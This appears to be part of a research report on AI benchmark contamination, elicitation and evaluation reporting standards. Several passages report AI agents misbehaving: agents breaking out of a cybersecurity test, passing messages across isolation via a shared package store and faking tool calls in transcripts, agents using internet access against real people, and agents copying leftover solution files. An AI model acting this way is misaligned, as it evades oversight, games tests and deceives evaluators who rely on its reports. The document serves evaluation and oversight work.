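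### When a clean result means something

A test that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found contamination that was there. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for roughly how many items, m, a tester needs:

**m ≈ (2.49 / (α × e))²**

Here α is the share of the benchmark that the model has seen. The detector's strength, e, is the difference between its average scores on seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of its scores on unseen items. The formula assumes a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection.

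Shihab and colleagues estimated the strength of the signal by training a small model on 200 SQuAD items, with four copies of each, and repeating the experiment five times. Putting their averages into the formula gives the number of items needed to detect exposure to 10% of a benchmark:

| What the model saw | Signal | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 | about 600 |
| Reworded version | 0.70 | about 1,300 |
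| Same words in a scrambled order | 0.44 | about 3,200 |
| Answer only | −0.01 | no detectable signal |

These numbers are probably too low. When the team tested sample sizes from the formula in nine other cases, the chance of detection was between 1% and 74% instead of 80%. But most of those samples were much smaller than those in the table, and the formula is least accurate for small samples. Even if the formula is accurate, a tester using the 30 problems from one year's AIME would need the model to have seen exact copies of about 45% of them.

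A negative result can therefore rule out only the kinds and amounts of exposure that the test had a good chance of detecting. To determine these, the tester needs some items that the model is known to have seen and comparable items that it is known not to have seen. Shihab and colleagues note that outside auditors of closed models generally lack such items. They usually can't search the training data either, and many can't see token probabilities. They can rarely certify that a model hasn't seen a test, though they may be able to prove that it has.

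The meaning of a positive result depends on the method. A very small p-value in the order test shows that the model saw the file, provided the order was arbitrary. A high CoDeC score shows only that the model is familiar with that kind of material. Neither result shows how many points the exposure added. Estimating that requires comparing scores, as ConStat does.

Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests can't yet replace open records of a model's training data. Such records let outsiders search the data themselves, but a search for exact wording would still miss paraphrases and translations.

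## Do secret, new or altered tests remove the problem?

Because detection often fails, test makers also try to prevent exposure or make it useless. They can mark their files so that developers leave them out of training, keep the items secret, write new items, alter old ones, or cut the model off from the internet during the test. None of these blocks all five routes by which answers reach a model. The table extends a scheme from Angulo and colleagues to six common remedies.

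| Remedy | Direct | Derivative | Temporal | Distributional | Acquired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker string | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Held-out test | Yes, while secret | No | No | No | Partly |
| Items written after the cutoff | Yes, at first | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Continually renewed test | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Altered copies of known items | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
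| No internet access | No | No | No | No | Partly |

### Marker strings and held-out tests

A canary string is a long random code that a test maker puts in every file of a benchmark. Almost nothing else on the web contains the code, so a developer can search its training data for the code and remove any file that contains it. A model that can recite the code has probably trained on one of those files.

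A canary string works only if developers search for the code and copies of the test keep it. Someone who posts a few questions on a forum will normally leave it out. SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests models for biological risks, adds canary strings to its tests but also checks whether any tasks have leaked.

A held-out test doesn't depend on developers filtering their training data. Angulo and colleagues claim that it only prevents models from training on the test items themselves, and most of the evidence supports them. A model may still have been trained on the documents used to write the test, or on similar items. Training on similar items was enough to raise Olmo 3's score on unseen MuSR problems by about 20 points.

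The claim is slightly too strong for the acquired route. Search agents found copies of public benchmarks on Hugging Face, which they couldn't have done with an unpublished test. But an agent can still find the answer to a secret item in a source document, or in a file the tester left within reach.

SecureBio keeps some of its tasks secret and regularly compares models' scores on them with scores on its other tasks. A model that does much better on the other tasks may have been exposed to them. When SecureBio runs private tests for developers, it withholds the solutions and reports only summary statistics, so that developers can't target particular tasks.

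### Who can see a secret test

FrontierMath shows that it can be hard to tell whether a test is secret. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, but its contract barred it from naming OpenAI as the funder without permission, which it received only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know who was funding the benchmark.

Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI has the statements and solutions for 250 of them and was to receive only the statements for the other 50. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material.

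The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would still see the statements of the 50 held-out problems. With the statements, a company could solve the problems itself, or train on similar ones, without ever receiving the official solutions. Access doesn't show that OpenAI did either, but it means that outsiders have to rely on a promise, and that the 50 problems are held out in a weaker sense than most readers would expect.

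Fifty problems are also too few to detect a small gap in scores. If a model solves about half of the problems in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 15 percentage points between the 250 problems OpenAI has in full and the 50 it doesn't.

Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Only 12 of the 338 problems are public, so mathematicians who hadn't worked on the benchmark had little chance to catch the errors earlier. Public tests can be just as faulty, as SWE-bench Verified was, but anyone can check their questions.

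Running a secret test can reveal its questions to the model's developer. A tester who uses a commercial model through its developer's servers sends every question to the company in readable form. The company can promise not to keep the questions, but the tester can't check. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), the alternative was for the developer to hand over its model weights and risk its intellectual property.

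Their employer, Google, has tried a way around this. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test inside a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chips also produce a signed fingerprint of the software they are running. Both sides check that it matches the software they agreed on, then send in the model and the questions over encrypted connections. The evaluator gets the overall results, and the enclave shuts down. The encryption adds less than 5% to the computing cost.

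The team ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on part of a private safety benchmark and on a set of prompts from Singapore's AI Safety Institute designed to elicit harmful content. The method still requires some trust. A flaw in the enclave's software could expose the questions, and so could a cloud provider and a chip manufacturer working together. In the pilot, Google supplied both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators depended heavily on the chips' protection. An enclave also does nothing beyond keeping the items secret, so it has every problem that a held-out test still has.

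### Newer items

A question written after a model's training cutoff can't have been in its training data, but the answer could have been. A test avoids this problem only if its answers also became known after the cutoff, and even then, older documents may have hinted at them.

LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems along with their publication dates, so a tester can compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff. In LiveCodeBench's 2024 results for problems from the practice site LeetCode, GPT-4o's scores fell considerably on those published from November 2023 onward, around its cutoff. A DeepSeek model's scores fell on those published from September 2023 onward. If the only cause had been harder problems, both models' scores should have fallen from the same date.

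Developers now often say which problems they used. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) gives scores on 175 LiveCodeBench problems from January to May 2025. Readers can compare those dates with the model's training cutoff, although they usually have to trust the developer's stated cutoff. A short window also leaves few problems, which makes scores less precise. A score of 70% on 175 problems would have a margin of error of about 7 points. The same window will not guard against contamination in a later model whose training data include those months.

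A continually renewed test replaces its items before this happens. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automated the process for MMBench, a test of questions about images. Its software finds recent images and discards those that don't suit the task. AI models then write a question, an answer and steps for working out the answer. Software tools carry out the steps, and the item is kept only if a language model that can't see the image reaches the same answer from the results.

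An update costs about $30 and takes one to two hours, which answers the usual objection that renewal is too expensive. In a manual check, 96% of the answers were correct. If that rate holds throughout, about 230 of the 5,900 new items have wrong answers. The image searches went back up to a year, so a recently trained model may have seen some of the pictures.

The new version ranked six models much as the original had, with a rank correlation of 0.83, which is what would result if three pairs of neighbouring models had swapped places. The correlation across individual types of task was only 0.43. If contamination had distorted the old ranking, a clean test should change it, so a stable ranking is not necessarily the sign of quality that Liu and colleagues take it to be. They also found weaker signs of memorisation on the new items, which is more direct evidence that renewal helped.

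In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point to another problem with repeatedly changing the test items. A higher score this year than last may reflect a better model or easier questions.

### Altered copies of known items

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark, varies the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. One version also adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer, which lowered scores by up to 65%. Angulo and colleagues interpret such failures as a sign of distributional contamination, but an irrelevant clause can also distract a solver who has never practised on similar problems.

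Rewording alone isn't a reliable remedy. In the 2026 experiments with deliberately exposed models, it stopped models from benefiting from memorised whole solutions in MATH, but not from memorised single facts in *LeakScale*. To make memorisation useless, a tester therefore has to change the correct answer, not only the wording. If a problem about 12 apples becomes one about 17, an answer that a model memorised or an agent copies from a website is wrong. Changing the answer is easy in arithmetic and much harder for factual questions, where it means asking about a different fact.

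### Is the new test cleaner or just harder?

A lower score on a new or altered test may mean that the old score was inflated or that the new items are harder. These explanations are difficult to separate for MMLU-CF, a 2024 replacement for MMLU. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on MMLU-CF's secret questions and about 88% on MMLU. But MMLU-CF was designed to be more challenging as well as less contaminated. For example, some of its questions replace an answer option with "None of the other choices", which makes it harder to succeed by elimination. The gap of about 15 points therefore can't all be due to inflation.

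*ConStat* uses reference models to separate the two effects, and people who haven't seen either test can serve the same purpose. If M is the model's score and R is the reference group's:

**estimated inflation = (M_old − M_new) − (R_old − R_new)**

Suppose a model drops from 85% on the old test to 70% on the new one, while people drop from 80% to 72%. The new test is 8 points harder for people, so the estimated inflation is 15 − 8 = 7 points. This assumes that the new items are harder for both groups to the same degree. Long numbers slow people down but hardly affect a model with a calculator, and an odd answer format may lower a model's score more than a person's. Replacing the human comparison group with older models that predate both tests avoids some of these differences, but those models may be too weak for a useful comparison.

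Matching the difficulty of the two tests beforehand, as was done for GSM1k, makes most of this correction unnecessary. MMLU-CF is split into a public half and a secret half, with similar difficulty and subjects in each. If later models do noticeably better on the public half, the most likely reason is that they were exposed to its questions.

### Cutting off the internet

Blocking internet access stops an agent from looking up answers online, but the agent can still use what the model learned in training and any files in the test environment. Testers therefore also have to remove old solutions and project histories from those files. A capable model may also get past the block, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed.

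Isolation can also make a model look weaker than it is, because a model without internet access loses legitimate documentation and tools. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute gave agents internet access in hacking tests because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents used that access to act against real people, so the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and tightened its controls before resuming most of its work.

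### NIST's blind-testing programme

In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which combines secret data with a neutral host. Organisations give NIST a task and original datasets that nobody else can access. Developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores. Because the data are original as well as secret, AITE can protect against derivative contamination better than a secret test written from public documents.

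NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, all of which involve images:

- 641 items on controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons
- 10,000 items on checking variations in the human genome
- 3,000 items on recognising public safety events, such as emergencies

The programme has yet to show that it can attract the most capable models. Participation is voluntary, and developers have to trust a government agency with their systems, which NIST promises to protect as controlled unclassified information. According to NIST's July road map (2026), AITE started with results from a single model, and its first phase will accept very few more. NIST eventually aims to have hundreds of tests. It warns in its *FAQs* that results on the current tasks may not carry over to new data and tasks, so a high score is weak evidence of a model's general ability.

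### Publishing a test that models can't learn from

In May 2026, Al-Lawati and colleagues proposed what they call contamination-resistant datasets. Test makers would publish their questions in a form that lets a model answer them but not usefully train on them.

The idea is to publish what a language model needs to answer a question, but withhold the question's text, which standard training needs. When a model reads a question, it converts the words into a large set of internal values. It needs only some of these to write an answer, mainly the key-value cache, which holds two sets of numbers for every token at every layer of the model. The test maker would run each question through a model and publish the cache, one further set of values for the last token, and the correct answer in plain text.

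One model can't use another's cache, so the proposal is to encode the questions with a widely used "anchor" model and have testers translate the values for the model they want to test. Other researchers have connected parts of different networks with little loss of performance, which gives some reason to think that translation could work. But Al-Lawati and colleagues don't report a trial of the whole process. If translation works better for models that resemble the anchor, those models will get higher scores for a reason unrelated to ability.

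The questions also may not stay hidden. Researchers have already reconstructed text from key-value caches, most successfully in models with an older attention design. Anyone with the anchor model might also be able to load a cache and tell the model to repeat the question. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest adding noise to the values or withholding the anchor model's weights, but noise could change the answers, and keeping the anchor secret would again require a trusted third party.

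The files would be large, about 50 GB for 100,000 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, although compression might reduce this to 350 MB. Outsiders still couldn't read the questions to check them for errors. The method also suits questions with a single, separate answer much better than conversations or agent tasks, where each step depends on what the model did before.

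## What should a report disclose about elicitation and contamination?

No method of building or running a test prevents every kind of contamination, so readers of a score need to know which precautions the tester took, as well as how hard the tester worked to bring out the model's abilities. A report that covers only one can still mislead them.

### Why a report needs both

Suppose two models take the same 500-item test. Model A scores 72% with a carefully tuned harness, but some of the items were in its training data, and the tester estimates that this added 6 points to its score. Model B, which has never seen the items, scores 68% with a small token budget. A larger budget would have added 5 points.

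| What the reader corrects for | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% | 68% | A by 4 points |
| Contamination only | 66% | 68% | B by 2 points |
| Elicitation only | 72% | 73% | B by 1 point |
| Both | 66% | 73% | B by 7 points |

Either correction alone puts model B ahead, but only by a point or two. On 500 items, chance could separate two equally good models by nearly 6 points, so a reader given only one correction couldn't say which model is better. With both corrections, model B leads by 7 points, which is harder to attribute to chance, although the corrections are themselves estimates.

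Researchers tend to study either contamination or elicitation, and Angulo and colleagues observe that the two literatures rarely cite each other. Even an uncontaminated score can be impossible to interpret if readers don't know the harness or the budget.

### How the two errors interact

A setting that changes one error often changes the other, although the table treats the corrections as independent. Web access is the clearest example, since an agent can use it to read legitimate documentation and to look up the answers.

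Suppose an agent solves 50% of a set of tasks offline and 62% with web access. In a third run, the tester keeps web access on but blocks all known copies of the test and its solutions, and the agent solves 57%. Roughly 7 of the 12 points came from legitimate material and 5 from leaked answers. Without the third run, the tester couldn't tell how much of the gain came from better elicitation and how much from contamination.

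A better harness can also reduce inflation, because exposure adds nothing on items the model would have solved anyway. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 20% of a test. With a weak harness it solves half of the other items, so it scores 60%, of which 10 points are inflation. With a strong harness it solves 70% of the other items and scores 76%, of which 6 points are inflation. Subtracting the 10 points measured with the weak harness from 76% would give 66%, which is 4 points too low.

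Other settings have similar effects. In the experiments that put copies of the MATH test into training data, a higher sampling temperature lowered the scores of heavily contaminated models much more than those of clean ones. A larger token budget gives an agent more time both to solve a problem and to search for somebody else's solution. An estimate of inflation is therefore safe to use only with the setup that produced it, so a report should describe that setup alongside the estimate.

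### Facts about the model and facts about the run

The developer can state a model version's training cutoff once because it is the same in every test, but the token budget can differ between runs and should be reported for each. If a report doesn't separate facts about the model from facts about individual tests, readers may assume that a precaution taken in one test applied to all of them.

The same split applies to contamination. Angulo and colleagues treat the four routes through training as a relationship between a dataset and a training corpus that someone can assess once, when the benchmark is released. Acquired contamination varies from run to run, so they conclude that the record must accompany the score as well as the benchmark.

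The description of the training routes as stable needs a qualification, because a benchmark that is clean for one model may be in the next model's training data. The result of a contamination check therefore applies only to the model and benchmark tested.

A report should name the provider as well as the model version. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers can serve the same model with different context lengths or at lower numerical precision, which can materially change the results.

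### What belongs in the record

To judge the elicitation shortfall, a reader needs everything that another tester would have to copy or could have improved:

- the model version and provider
- the harness and its version
- the prompts, tools and sampling settings
- the token budget
- the number of attempts and how the tester combined them
- any tuning data
- the safeguards that were active

Disclosures need to be specific. In the coding manual for their audit, Angulo and colleagues give only partial credit to a made-up system card's description of its harness as a "standard internal evaluation stack", because no reader could look that harness up. They want the harness named, tied to a public version or fully described.

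A report should also disclose discarded settings, because picking the best of many prompts can inflate the score. The network asks evaluators to record which settings they tried and rejected, and why they chose the final ones.

Readers need the training cutoff and a separate entry for each of the five routes to judge score inflation, because a precaution against one route may not protect against the others. For agents, the report should also state what network access they had, which files were in the test environment, and whether anyone reviewed the transcripts.

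The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test, shows why a report needs more than one line about the network. Angulo and colleagues summarise an independent investigation by two METR staff and a Redwood Research contractor. Within hours, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, the secret strings that count as answers. OpenAI says this could be done from the benchmark's published code, without a breach. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another also exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages.

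The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. The investigators estimated that more than 7% of them contained faked tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The faking they found was small in scale and easy to spot. Still, transcripts come from inside the test environment, and an agent that has escaped may be able to alter them. Evaluators should separately record whether anything outside the environment was monitoring its boundary.

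Finally, a report needs to state how uncertain its results are. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department, recommends a confidence interval for almost every evaluation. When two models answer the same questions, testers can often compare them more precisely item by item than by comparing their intervals. The report should also name the method used to calculate any margin of error, because methods can differ in precision. CAISI analysed 22 models on three benchmarks with a statistical model known as a GLMM, and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

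### A worked record

This record is invented. An independent organisation tests how well an agent fixes software bugs. In March 2026, its engineers wrote 400 tasks from public reports of bugs that nobody had fixed yet, and wrote their own reference solutions. The right-hand column shows what each fact belongs to.

| Field | Entry | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate what a skilled programmer could get from the model after a few days of tuning | Run |
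| Model version | Model M 2.1 | Model |
| Provider | The developer's own service, 8–12 June 2026 | Run |
| Harness | A public harness, version 1.4, unmodified | Run |
| Prompts | Final prompt published; 12 others tried and rejected | Run |
| Tools | Command line, code editor and package store; no browser | Run |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1, highest reasoning effort | Run |
| Token budget | 5 million per attempt; 81 of 900 attempts reached the limit | Run |
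| Larger budget | On the 100 tuning tasks, 10 million tokens raised the score from 61% to 64% | Run |
| Attempts | Three on each of 300 tasks; the score is the average success rate | Run |
| Tuning data | 100 separate tasks for choosing prompts; no fine-tuning | Run |
| Safeguards | The developer's usual ones; no refusals | Run |
| Training cutoff | 31 January 2026, according to the developer | Model |
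| Direct contamination | Controlled: tasks unpublished, and the developer agreed not to keep them | Model and test |
| Derivative contamination | Not controlled: some of the bug reports predate the cutoff | Model and test |
| Temporal contamination | Unknown (unverifiable): all fixes came after the stated cutoff, which the tester can't confirm | Model and test |
| Distributional contamination | Unknown (not assessed): no altered tasks | Model and test |
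| Acquired contamination | Controlled, except in six attempts | Run |
| Network access | Blocked, except for a package store that no other run shared; a firewall outside the environment logged all traffic | Run |
| Transcript review | A language model scanned all 900 transcripts, and people read 100. Six successful attempts had copied a leftover solution file and count as failures | Run |
| Result | 64.0% (576 of 900 attempts) | Run |
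| Uncertainty | ±4.8 points, from the spread of the 300 task averages | Run |
| Conflicts of interest | The developer paid for the computing but had no say over publication | Run |

The tester could have reported 75% from the same runs without stating anything false, if at least one of the three attempts succeeded on 225 of the 300 tasks. The entry for attempts shows that 64% is the average for a single try.

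Two entries give the size of an error. Doubling the budget added 3 points on the tuning tasks, so a user with a larger budget might score slightly above 64%, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure. Counting the six copied solutions as successes would have raised the score to 64.7%. Without copying, the model would probably have scored between 64% and 64.7%, because it might have solved some of those six tasks itself.

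The two entries are unknown for different reasons. An outside tester cannot confirm when a company stopped collecting training data. But the tester could have checked for distributional contamination by renaming some functions, altering some of the bugs and running the agent again, so the missing check is a weakness in the test.

### What the existing proposals ask for

No existing voluntary standard covers all of this. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help with chemical or biological weapons, after consulting 23 experts. The standard is strong on elicitation. Under it, a report should give the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation techniques, the number of runs and the results under alternative conditions. The report should also state what result would "rule in" or "rule out"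 a dangerous ability.

STREAM's checklist has no item on contamination, perhaps because underestimating a model's capabilities is the more dangerous mistake in this field. But inflated scores also matter, because they could lead to burdensome restrictions on a harmless model.

The US draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, covers everything from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results, for both language models and agents. NIST presents it as voluntary and took comments until 31 March 2026. It still seems to be a draft. The international network's guidance of July 2026 cites the initial public draft, and NIST listed no final version among its centre's updates in early December, though this is weak evidence because the list also omits the announcement of the draft. The centre has since moved on to measuring uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using AI, and NIST is taking comments on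 a draft about it, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), until February 2027.

The network built on NIST's draft in what UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes as the network's first best-practice guidance. The guidance is very detailed on elicitation. It says testers should record their changes to the protocol, the reasoning effort, the safeguards and any attempts to get around them, and keep full logs of both the model and the grader. It mentions contamination as something to consider when choosing a benchmark and when looking for faults in a run, but doesn't ask testers to report what they found about each route of contamination. Tests of agents, where looking up answers is the biggest concern, are outside its scope, although the network says that many of the practices apply to them.

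Evaluation Cards, a 2026 proposal by Avijit Ghosh and colleagues, combine information about the benchmark, the model and the run in one machine-readable record. They are the furthest along in practice. Angulo and colleagues report that the cards already cover 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. But they object that the cards record contamination in a single line, among the facts fixed before the run starts, so the entry can't reflect anything the agent found during the test.

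Angulo and colleagues' own form has four fields. One gives results for subgroups of items, because a good average can hide failure on, for example, rare diseases. Another covers elicitation by listing the harness and its version, the budget, the number of attempts and how the tester combined them. A third covers contamination, with an entry for each of the five routes. The last states whether anyone can generate fresh items.

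Each contamination entry is "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". A tester who enters "unknown" should add one of three reasons: nobody outside the company could know, nobody checked, or somebody knows but won't tell. This distinguishes a gap the tester acknowledges from a question the tester never considered. It also makes the form usable for closed models, where requiring certainty would penalise the most candid testers.

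| Proposal | Elicitation | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Detailed, including safeguards and alternative conditions | No item |
| International network | Detailed, including rejected settings | A factor in choosing tests and checking runs, with no entry for each route |
| Evaluation Cards | Partial | One line, fixed before the run |
| Four-field form | Five basic facts, with STREAM for the rest | An entry for each of five routes |

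Angulo and colleagues designed their form to accompany a fuller record such as STREAM, and together the two would cover nearly everything in the worked example. But the form is harder to fill in than it looks. Their sample record, for a medical genetics test, marks acquired contamination as "controlled" because the network was off and somebody had read the transcripts. They point out that the entry should be "unknown" under their own rules because nothing monitored the boundary.

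A more serious limitation is that the form records whether a tester controlled for a route, but not how many points that route added or removed. A reader couldn't redo the comparison of models A and B from the form, because that required knowing that exposure added 6 points and that a larger budget would add 5. For elicitation, the results under alternative conditions that STREAM calls for supply some of this information. For contamination, a report could give the score with and without suspect items, or on original and altered versions. These estimates are often rough, but a rough estimate with a margin of error is more useful than "unknown" alone.

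### Objections to disclosure

Publishing how a tester got dangerous help from a model could teach others to do the same. This is a good reason to withhold a jailbreak or a fine-tuning recipe, but not the whole record. ISED proposes different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the model's developer. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer leave sensitive details out of its public report if it gave them to an independent body and published that body's statement.

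Much of the useful information isn't sensitive. A tester can state that five specialists spent three weeks on a model, using up to 50 million tokens per task and 1,000 examples for fine-tuning, without revealing the prompts or examples. Readers could then judge whether a likely attacker would try harder. They would still have to trust the independent body about the quality of the work.

Disclosure can also cause contamination, because a published transcript may contain a test question and its solution, which can then end up in training data. ISED recommends keeping a large proportion of items private, partly because developers can use released items to generate similar practice material. CAISI suggests sharing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, so that outsiders can look for cheating while the other items stay private.

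Most of the record can be completed without disclosing training data, which developers may say is a trade secret. The tester can check for distributional contamination by altering the tasks, and for acquired contamination by reading transcripts, without seeing any training data. For the other three routes, the developer can search its own data and publish the overlap with each benchmark, along with the search method. If the developer refuses, the entry for its model can be "unknown (withheld)". Angulo and colleagues argue that if such entries accumulate on the same routes, they show where readers most need a statement from the developer.

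A developer could also give outside auditors the texts they need to check their detectors, perhaps a few hundred that were in the training data and a few hundred that were not. These samples could come from public sources and would reveal very little about the rest of the data.

It is fair to object that detailed reporting takes a lot of work, especially for small testers. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers write their reports on aggressive commercial schedules, and a system card may cover dozens of tests. A full page on each would make the document very long. In a separate draft on documenting models and datasets, NIST lists a trade-off between making documents informative and keeping them manageable.

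But stating what happened takes much less work than running additional checks. The harness already holds the version, settings, budget and number of attempts, and software can copy them into a file attached to the report. Testers need to enter facts about the model only once for all the tests. Reviewing transcripts, altering tasks and repeating runs with a larger budget take substantial time and money, and a tester who lacks the time or money for them can enter "not assessed". ISED suggests that expectations should depend on the possible impact and risk of the system, so a weapons test would need more checks than a trivia quiz. It is unclear how long the four-field form takes to complete, because Angulo and colleagues haven't yet studied testers filling it in.

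The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders can't check most of these claims. A developer could write "controlled" five times without having done anything. Angulo and colleagues accept this and say their form makes it obvious when a claim is missing but can't prevent false claims. They also warn that a form people fill in as a formality would be worse than having no form, since readers might mistake the completed form for evidence.

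Detailed claims are at least easier to test than vague ones. If a report names a public harness, its version and the settings, another team can repeat the run and see whether it gets a similar score. Published transcripts let people make checks that nobody had thought of at the time of the test. The SWE-bench project hosts the logs behind its leaderboard entries. CAISI notes that after people discovered agents could read fixes in a project's history, they reviewed those logs to see how much the loophole had affected the rankings.

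Claims about training data are much harder to verify, since outsiders can sometimes disprove a developer's denial of contamination but can rarely confirm it. An auditor working inside the company could search the data and publish only the result. Readers would need to know who paid the auditor and whether the company could block or edit the findings, which is why ISED wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer.

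## What do developers disclose, and what must they disclose?

Most published scores come with some information about the harness or settings, but rarely enough for another team to repeat the test. There is even less information about contamination. Laws that require AI companies to report on their safety testing largely let the companies decide the details of the tests. The most specific rules on elicitation are in a voluntary European code.

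### An audit of 38 documents

Angulo and colleagues checked how much of their four-field form could be filled in from existing documents. Two coders from outside the team reviewed 41 documents, 38 of which stayed in the audit: 12 system cards, 19 benchmark papers and 7 reports by third-party evaluators. The coders looked only at the first capability score in each document's main text, so that the results reflected typical practice rather than a developer's best-documented test. They marked each item as fully reported, partly reported, absent or not applicable.

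A document counted as fully reporting elicitation if it identified the harness and gave at least two of the following: the harness version, the budget, the number of attempts and how the tester combined the attempts. The table shows the share of documents that fully reported each item and, in brackets, the share that mentioned it at all.

| Item | System cards | Benchmark papers | Third-party reports | All |
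|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 0% (100%) | 21% (95%) | 14% (71%) | 13% (92%) |
| Direct contamination | 0% (0%) | 11% (37%) | 0% (14%) | 5% (21%) |
| Derivative contamination | 0% (0%) | 0% (21%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (11%) |
| Temporal contamination | 0% (17%) | 16% (16%) | 0% (14%) | 8% (16%) |
| Distributional contamination | 0% (0%) | 16% (21%) | 0% (0%) | 8% (11%) |
| Acquired contamination | 0% (44%) | 0% (40%) | 14% (29%) | 5% (38%) |

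No document fully addressed all five routes of contamination. The figures for the acquired route cover only the 21 tests in which the model could access something beyond its own weights, and the 5% represents a single report. The 13% for elicitation may include documents that give no budget, because a document qualified if it stated the harness, its version and the number of attempts.

On average, system cards reported one of the five elicitation facts, while benchmark papers reported 2.3. The team had predicted that system cards would report more. System cards have less space for each test. The rule of coding only the first score may also lower their average, since details a card gives about later tests aren't counted.

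### How far the coders agreed

The two coders often disagreed. Angulo and colleagues measured their agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the eight items in the audit, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35. When one of the coders later recoded five documents without seeing the earlier codes, kappa between the two sets of codes was 0.84.

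Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, can be very low even when coders usually agree. In the audit, the coders agreed on derivative contamination in 79% of the 29 documents, but kappa was zero. This would happen if, for example, one coder marked it as absent in every document and the other found a partial mention in six, because shuffling the second coder's marks at random would also give 79% agreement. The low kappa mostly reflects how rarely anyone discusses derivative contamination.

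The kappas for individual items are a better guide to the coders' consistency than the kappa for all eight items combined, which is 0.46 and higher than that of any single item. Combining the items mixes common and rare ones, which lowers the agreement expected by chance from an average of 0.693 to 0.554. This raises kappa even though observed agreement is 0.759 either way.

Rarity doesn't explain the disagreement about elicitation or acquired contamination. For elicitation, one coder accepted the description of the harness in 11 documents and the other didn't. One of the study's authors, who knew its hypotheses, settled these cases by marking all 11 as partial. If all 11 had counted as full, the rate for elicitation would have been about 42% instead of 13%. For acquired contamination, 10 of the last 18 disagreements were about whether the item applied to the test, and different decisions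 could have put the rate anywhere from 0% to 45%.

The finding that no document covered all five routes is much more reliable. Neither coder marked derivative contamination as fully addressed in any document they both coded, so resolving their disagreements differently could not have produced a document that covered all five. The exact percentages are less reliable, and 19 of the 38 documents came from only seven organisations, which tend to reuse their own templates.

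### Three reports on dangerous capabilities

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) is narrower but gives more detail on elicitation. It compares the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025.

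Two analysts assessed most of the benchmarks separately, then all three authors settled the differences and invited the companies to object. On its best-documented benchmark, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, the Claude report 11 of 23, and the Gemini report 5 of 19. The companies could learn a lot from one another, because 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more of the reports.

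None of the three reports described its elicitation in full. None stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusions, either.

A missing detail about method can hide a real difference between models. OpenAI's report gave o3 and the earlier o1 the same score, 59%, on a version of a virology troubleshooting test with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must select every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version had reached their ceiling. OpenAI's report named the format, but readers could not have known how much it mattered.

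Three reports are too few to show what the industry does, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed. Their comparison provides no evidence about contamination, which STREAM doesn't cover.

### An earlier survey of training data

Reporting on contamination was already patchy in 2024. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024; a different team from the one that wrote GSM1k) examined the main models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. It gave a developer credit for either releasing its training data or publishing figures on overlap with its test sets and explaining how it calculated them.

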